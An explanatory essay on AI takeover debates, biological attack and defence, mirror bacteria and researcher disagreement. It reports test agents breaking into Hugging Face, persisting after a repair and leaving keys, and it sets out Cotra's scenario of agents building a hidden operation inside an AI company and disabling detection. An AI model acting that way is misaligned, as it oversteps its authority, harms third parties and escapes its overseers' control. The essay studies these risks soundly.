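The agents broke into one company, which is far from controlling the world. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. They had no weapons or factories, and they were trying to score well on a test. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls it a textbook case of AI pursuing success at a task in ways its creators didn't intend. Schneier compares the incident to the computer worm that the student Robert Morris released in 1988,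 which also escaped from an experiment. The worm disrupted a sizeable part of the early internet but didn't lead to anyone losing control of the world.

In Cotra's takeover scenario, AI agents would first gain control of an AI company from within. They would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the systems that might detect it. As the company built more capable models, the agents would bring them into the operation. The company would hand over more and more of its work to these models, until the agents controlled how it developed AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same models, and the agents could seize power by force.

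The July agents carried out some of the early steps on this path. They took over internal systems, kept going after a repair and left behind keys that later agents used. They put little effort into hiding from people, though Cotra thinks they could easily have done so if people had been the ones they wanted to fool. The later steps require people to keep trusting and expanding the system for months or years, and the incident provides no evidence about those steps.

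Several readers of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum were doubtful. One listed ways AI might take over, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and thought most wouldn't be available within six months. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. A third suggested that "rogue" was the wrong word for systems that were only trying very hard to finish a task.

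The agents broke into Hugging Face, though the third reader may be right about motives. The question about disconnected machines is a good one for tests of hacking ability, but it is less helpful for ordinary work, because companies want agents that can use the internet and talk to each other.

In reply to doubts like the first reader's, Cotra distinguished between setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and taking over. She expects agents to be capable of the first by around the end of February 2027, about six months after her post, but doesn't claim that a takeover would follow by then. If nobody has reported such an operation by that date, she may have been wrong, or the agents may have hidden it well.

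## Trials and expert assessments of biological attack and defence

People who doubt that defence can work often use biology as their example because nobody can switch off a germ that has started to spread, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents by switching off its own computers. A germ copies itself without further effort from the attacker, while the defenders have to protect billions of people.

Barak and Greenblatt could only guess at the cost of defence. Nobody can ethically test a real attack, so better evidence has to be indirect. It comes from a laboratory trial with a harmless virus, AI companies' judgements of their own models, and expert assessments of organisms that don't exist yet.

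### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that an attacker would also need to do. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

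Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

AI may still have helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

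The trial couldn't estimate AI's effect more precisely because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

It did show that an AI model's high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

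Hong and colleagues warn that their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate. The models used in the trial are now old. GPT-5 became available only 15 days before the trial ended, and much stronger models have followed. An experienced biologist might also get more out of AI than a beginner by asking better questions and recognising mistakes. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

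The trial provides even less evidence about an AI acting for itself, because such an AI wouldn't have to teach a beginner anything. The AI's main difficulty would be getting the physical work done, either by robots or by skilled people it paid or deceived. METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee suggests that robots weren't close to doing such work. The trial is therefore most relevant to the optimists' main worry, which is people misusing AI.

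### What developers conclude about newer models

Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, was the first Anthropic released with stronger protections against helping people make weapons. Anthropic described the protections as a precaution, because its tests could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The trial's results don't contradict that decision, since the plausible range for the effect of using the models includes a substantial benefit.

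Anthropic has since become more confident that its models could help. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, the company now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons and depends on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, does not reach CB-2.

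Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that the company releases it in two forms. The general-use form, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Critics have focused on CB-2. The outside assessment found that Anthropic's newest automated test for it dated from May, before Mythos 5.1 existed, and called for more tests with human participants and for independent assessments. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach. The threshold used to cover any significant help to people trying to make new weapons, but now a model must substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, so an AI that removed some other obstacle would no longer count.

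*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections related to CB-2 for an earlier model, Mythos 5, despite judging that the model fell short of the threshold. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on which obstacles an AI makes easier to overcome. These levels would be useful because the hardest step may differ between attackers. For example, a well-funded group without experts needs different help from experts who lack money.

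These judgements are weaker evidence than a trial because the developer mostly chooses and interprets the tests behind them. The conclusion that a model falls short of CB-2 also suits the developer, so it needs outside checking more than the conclusion that a model meets CB-1 does.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

The mirror bacterium is the most alarming new organism anyone has described in detail. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create one, published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They explain that many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, and could in principle work just as well as an ordinary one.

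Immune systems recognise and destroy germs largely with molecules that fit the germs' own. These would fit mirror molecules badly, as a left-handed glove fits a right hand, so mirror bacteria might multiply inside people, animals and plants without triggering an effective response. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would fail against them for the same reason. Adamala and colleagues, most of whom began the work as sceptics, could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including people.

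They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They said funders should refuse to pay for attempts, governments should prevent the production of a few essential components, and regulators should consider monitoring purchases of some raw materials. They didn't want new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting medicines. Experts at a meeting summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life* also called for a clear distinction between these molecules and mirror organisms that can reproduce.

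The warning has had some effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support attempts to create mirror life. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, research towards mirror bacteria had stopped. But some interest in making them remains. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where researchers discussed the benefits of creating mirror life as well as the risks.

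### How dangerous and how distant they are

Later work suggests that the immune system would have some defences left. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror-image building blocks, and that an experimental vaccine produced antibodies against one of these coats. It concludes that mammals are "not completely defenseless" but that the remaining response probably wouldn't be enough.

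Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare the likely effect of mirror bacteria to rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40% of people who have them, even with aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably get past more of the immune system than either disorder disables. The comparison isn't independent confirmation of the original warning, because Cooper co-wrote that warning and Sweere works for a fund set up to continue the discussion.

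The main published criticism comes from Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules. He argued in Nature that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He also suggested that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do, because some of its molecules would be less uniform in handedness.

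Experts at a September 2025 workshop held a wide range of opinions on how immune systems would respond to mirror bacteria, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They also asked whether the bacteria could survive in the wild and whether natural predators could eat them, but they didn't resolve these questions.

Zhu opposes early bans and would use the first ordinary cell that scientists assemble from parts as a checkpoint. He argues that governments would still have time to act then, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of step-by-step approach. They expect few reliable warning signs and think it might already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds.

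The scientists who wrote for Think Global Health thought somebody could build mirror bacteria within ten to 30 years. If AI compressed a century of progress into five years, as one of Barak's critics expected, that work would take six to 18 months. Laboratory experiments might not speed up that much, since cells need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. Even so, Zhu's checkpoint would leave much less time to pass a law than he imagines. His argument is much more reassuring about the next few years of human research than about research by superhuman AI.

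### Defences against ordinary and engineered germs

Optimists such as Buterin rely mainly on defences that work against many germs at once. Some of these defences are much closer to being ready than others.

Protective equipment is the most mature defence. A well-fitting respirator filters particles out of the air whatever germ they carry. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable respirators for all 340 million people in the United States would cost about $10 billion. A rich country could easily afford that, even though it would be a thousand times the cost of a hypothetical $10 million attack. But respirators help only if people have them in time and keep wearing them, which is hard while eating or sleeping.

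Air filters and ultraviolet lamps also work without anyone identifying the germ. Hospitals have used both for decades. Fitting them in most homes, schools and offices would require a very large building programme, and a newer kind of ultraviolet light that may be safe to shine directly on people needs more testing.

Early detection is less advanced. Health agencies routinely test sewage for known viruses. To notice an unfamiliar germ, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and recognise that something in it was spreading, and few places do this regularly. Such monitoring would be especially valuable against a germ that spread before causing symptoms, like the ones in *AI 2027*.

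Vaccines can be very effective but arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines became available about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, although designing them took only days. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, so better AI design tools alone wouldn't remove it.

### What would still work against mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would defeat some of these defences but barely affect others. Filters and respirators trap particles physically, so the handedness of the bacteria's molecules shouldn't matter. Ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as readily as ordinary DNA.

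Ordinary sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria because it relies on natural enzymes that can't read mirror DNA. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) warns that existing detection tools may not suit cells with unusual chemistry. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes using light to detect mirror life instead, but turning that proposal into a worldwide monitoring network would take much more work.

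Cooper and Sweere say that messenger-RNA vaccines, the kind that developers produced fastest against COVID-19, wouldn't work against mirror bacteria, but that other kinds might. They expect some existing antibiotics to remain effective, although in the simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, antibiotics bound less well to mirror versions of their targets. Even a good antibiotic normally needs help from the immune system, which might barely work against mirror bacteria in any patient.

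Crops are the hardest to protect:

| Defence | People exposed to mirror bacteria | Crops in open fields |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Should work while people wear them | No use |
| Air filters and ultraviolet light | Should work indoors | No use, though they could protect plants in sealed buildings |
| Detection | Needs new methods | Could show where the bacteria had spread, but not remove them |
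| Vaccines | Uncertain, and the fastest kind wouldn't work | No use |
| Antibiotics | Some might work, probably less well than usual | Small areas only, with constant treatment |
| Resistant varieties | Not applicable | Conceivable for a few species |

Adamala and colleagues considered resistant crops, mirror antibiotics and viruses that would attack mirror bacteria, and thought them very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading. The main problem is that nobody could apply them throughout the natural world. Cooper and Sweere call environmental control "close to hopeless".

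Saving ecosystems is harder than keeping people alive, however. Rice, wheat and maize supply a large share of the world's food, so a few resistant varieties could save many lives even if most wild plants died. But nobody has made such a variety, and world grain reserves cover only a few months of consumption. Farms in sealed buildings could feed some people for longer, but someone would have to build them before the attack.

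Preventing mirror life is much cheaper than any of these countermeasures. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers to stop anyone from creating it, and to treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

Their strategy depends on persuading scientists and governments that they would suffer too, which might not deter an AI that didn't need crops or people. The parts useful against such an AI would be those that don't depend on the attacker's fear, such as controls on essential components and monitoring of purchases. Those controls would have to be in place before an AI could get around them.

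## What surveys, interviews and structured debates show about researchers

The three camps come from one reader's comment on Barak's essay, and the comment doesn't show how many researchers belong to each. Surveys and interviews give only a rough idea, because they mostly cover when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. They include much less about takeoff speed and very little about whether aligned AI could stop misaligned AI. Structured debates have shown more clearly what people disagree about, but they have changed few minds.

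### Why some researchers expect people to fix the problems

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely. They were Christiano, Hanson, the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. All five seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump.

A main reason for the interviewed researchers' optimism was that they expected AI to develop gradually, which would let people fix problems as they appeared. Shah gave this as his primary reason, and Christiano and Gleave mentioned it too. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, thought this expectation explained much of their disagreement with MIRI. In her view, MIRI's researchers expected a faster takeoff, and they expected developers to fix each problem only superficially and then resume using the AI.

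Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made a quick repair and resumed testing. That is closer to what MIRI expected than to what Shah hoped for, though one case can't show what companies usually do.

The five were optimists only by comparison with MIRI. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, which leaves a 10% chance that it wouldn't be. A reader of Bergal's summary worried that people would miss this. Expecting people to fix problems in time also differs from expecting aligned AI to defeat misaligned AI. Christiano expected the first to some extent, but in the same year he published *What failure looks like*, which describes people permanently losing control.

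Bergal noticed that many of the interviewees' arguments weren't technical, such as claims about whether AI researchers would stop to correct a broken system and how often problems that look hopeless get solved within ten years. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of these claims. Shah and Gleave both said they understood other people's views less well than they would like. AI Impacts chose all five interviewees for their optimism, so their agreement doesn't show how common their views are.

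### What AI researchers think of safety arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

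In this group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% held the compatible view that people generally overstate those risks.

Field found two clusters of beliefs among respondents. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Drexler wants AI to work as a set of limited services but thinks people have to design it that way, so he doesn't fit neatly into either cluster.

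The small group of safety researchers stood out for rejecting the claim that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.3, while academics averaged 2.9. They were also more inclined to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.6 to the academics' 2.4. So some of the disagreement about risk may come from different expectations of what current methods can achieve.

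Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to avoid being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

People who knew more of the vocabulary were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

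The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. The concern could also come before the knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field tested whether arguments change minds by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts had a clear effect, but only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The test also involved only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from learning a subject.

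### Where the arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They classified each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Then they compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find the premises that conflicted.

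Disagreements about existential risk were mostly over causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues counted "root" disagreements, those that don't follow from some other disagreement. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% value judgements. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what AI can do now, and they mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible.

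Researchers disagree on the main question of whether attack or defense would win. LeCun argued on the podcast that each person will have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence permanently, argued that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risks.

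The models identified several root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, including whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a large number of good AIs could make failures recoverable. If these are separate questions, as the models' analysis suggests, the two men could agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree about defending against it.

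This method has weaknesses. The guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, and someone who talks a lot about AI counts for more than someone who mentions it once. Language models did nearly all the analysis, although two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers. LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes, so neither could answer the other.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

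The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available, did better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Overall, this implies about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

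In January 2025, Barak gave a much shorter estimate of two to four years, but he was describing technical abilities and didn't require them to be cheap. The wording of the institute's question also matters, because the panellists were predicting when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader welcomed the correction of an earlier report that had misdescribed a similarly framed question.

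The panel's forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040 rose somewhat between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. On the institute's ten-point scale of technological importance, where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI is also progressing faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

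Sorting people into camps can make them seem more certain than they are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts also fell far short of AI companies' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

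A survey in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) came closer to the dispute about takeoff. It covered how much AI research might speed up once AI could automate it, but it was a pilot with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The larger studies cover the main question only in passing:

| Study | Who took part | Takeoff speed | Defence against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
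| AI Impacts interviews | Five relative optimists, at least three of them safety researchers | Yes | Only whether people will fix problems as they appear |
| Field | AI researchers and engineers, with about ten safety researchers | No | Only whether people can turn off AI that behaves badly |
| Koçak and colleagues | Podcast guests | When guests raised it | When guests raised it |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI scientists, other experts, superforecasters and the public | Only when "rapid AI progress" might happen | Not in the main results |

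None of these studies can show what share of safety researchers belongs to each camp. A useful survey would ask a broad sample of these researchers how much computing power defenders would need to stop a given attack, and how much they expect aligned AI to have.

### A debate that ended in a wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano, the best-known representatives of the fast and gradual views, tried in 2021 to find out exactly where they disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote his line-by-line comments on "Takeoff Speeds" on 14 September and then talked with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript in November.

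Much of the argument was about whether smooth improvement in a technology has smooth effects. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its developers. It would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to get caught. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would act, so a small improvement in ability would cause a large change in behaviour.

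Yudkowsky and Christiano both tried not to cherry-pick analogies, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that neither entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky returned to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano preferred computers, ships and chess programs. More examples of either kind were unlikely to persuade the other side.

A bet could have helped, but Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction that they disagreed about and that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky suggested some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including companies spending $10 trillion to train one model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect to see many such programmers, and didn't expect such a model until people had already faced the danger of misaligned AI. They did disagree about whether the world economy would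 double in the space of four years before any catastrophe. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was about to end, so he would have little time to benefit from winning.

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the question as whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

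Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, Christiano would gain by a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Some readers thought doubling was far too much for a guess about one contest. Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

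In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. Neither system solved the last and hardest problem, so Christiano was right about that part. But the wager was about the gold medal, and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

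The medals are weaker evidence about takeoff than the wager might suggest. Christiano had written that a gold would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people work on a problem than on steadily building larger models. But he warned that the wager had little to do with whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. Few people had worked on AI that proves theorems, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

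Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little even about AI's mathematical ability. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less surprised, but the wager didn't test his belief that AI could go from economically unimportant to unstoppable almost at once.

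### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute had already found large disagreements about AI in a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters in 2022 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) describes the follow-up, held in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy,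 the foundation that funded the project.

They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. These were the groups' median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
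| The same chance, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that exceeds people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved only slightly closer together, partly for reasons outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

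Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them. This counts against Field's suggestion that people are sceptical mainly because they don't know the arguments. The sceptics here spent two working weeks studying them and remained sceptical. But most of these sceptics weren't AI researchers, so Field could still be right about some of the people he surveyed.

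Despite their different headline estimates, both groups thought very capable AI would almost certainly arrive this century, and both saw a substantial chance that it would eventually do great harm. But the sceptics thought the harm would take centuries to come about. They started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted forecasts that rest on long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many other large animals after people arrived on their continents.

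Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The last two are about defence. Barak and Greenblatt disagreed about the same things when they argued over mirror bacteria.

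The project's definition of catastrophe probably made the gap look wider than a question about control would have. It covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Someone who expected AI to take over and leave most people alive could therefore give a low estimate. Greenblatt said in a comment that he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

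### What would change people's minds

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

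An example in their report shows why even a good question narrows the disagreement so little. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Seeing the sign would more than triple the estimate but still leave it more than 20 percentage points below that of someone who started at 25% and didn't move.

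The concerned participants most wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or visibly try to gain power. Near-term economic effects and most improvements in AI's abilities wouldn't have changed many minds in either group, so a longer time horizon on METR's tasks may persuade hardly anyone that AI is more dangerous.

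The Hugging Face attack is much closer to what the sceptics asked for, because the agents acted on their own initiative, although they never copied themselves beyond OpenAI's control. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether such demonstrations persuade people as much as the sceptics expected.

Both groups said that a change of mind among their peers would strongly influence their own views. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would assume their peers had learned something new, rather than because they wanted to fit in. Either way, the opinions in a survey aren't fully independent, so ten safety researchers who all trust the same two colleagues provide less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

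### Common ground with "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have been among the sharpest public critics of *AI 2027*. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that intelligence by itself gives an AI power over people, since people become more capable as their tools improve.

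They are closest to the optimists on defence. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI, and they expect defenders to benefit from AI too, for example by using it to find flaws in their own software. Unlike Barak, they don't expect superhuman AI soon, so their confidence depends partly on having plenty of time.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built AGI that could do people's work in general, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

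This agreement is conditional, so neither side had to give up its main forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can support watching for an intelligence explosion because it would be disastrous, even if they think it very unlikely. But the statement shows that much of the dispute is about whether strong AGI is close, and that the two sides disagree less about what it would mean if it were.

### How public positions moved in 2026

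In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote that they expected advanced AI slightly sooner than before and were somewhat more confident in their estimates. Public statements about what to do changed more. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

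Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

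Every camp has reasons to support slowing down AI development, so supporting it doesn't show that someone expects a fast takeoff. Researchers in Yudkowsky's camp expect no defence to work against superintelligence. Someone who shares Christiano's view might want time to learn from smaller failures before AI runs too much of the economy, and Buterin wants time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor could welcome outside evaluators without expecting any takeoff.

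Company leaders also have commercial reasons to support a slowdown. A slowdown that binds every company protects whichever one is ahead, and promising to slow down may help prevent stricter laws.

We can't tell which camp someone is in from their opposition to a slowdown either. They might think AI is harmless, or they might expect a fast takeoff and fear that a less careful project would build advanced AI first. How someone would use the extra time is a better guide. An optimist would spend it building defences, while someone who expects a fast takeoff would use it to make the ban permanent, or at least to keep it until somebody had solved alignment.
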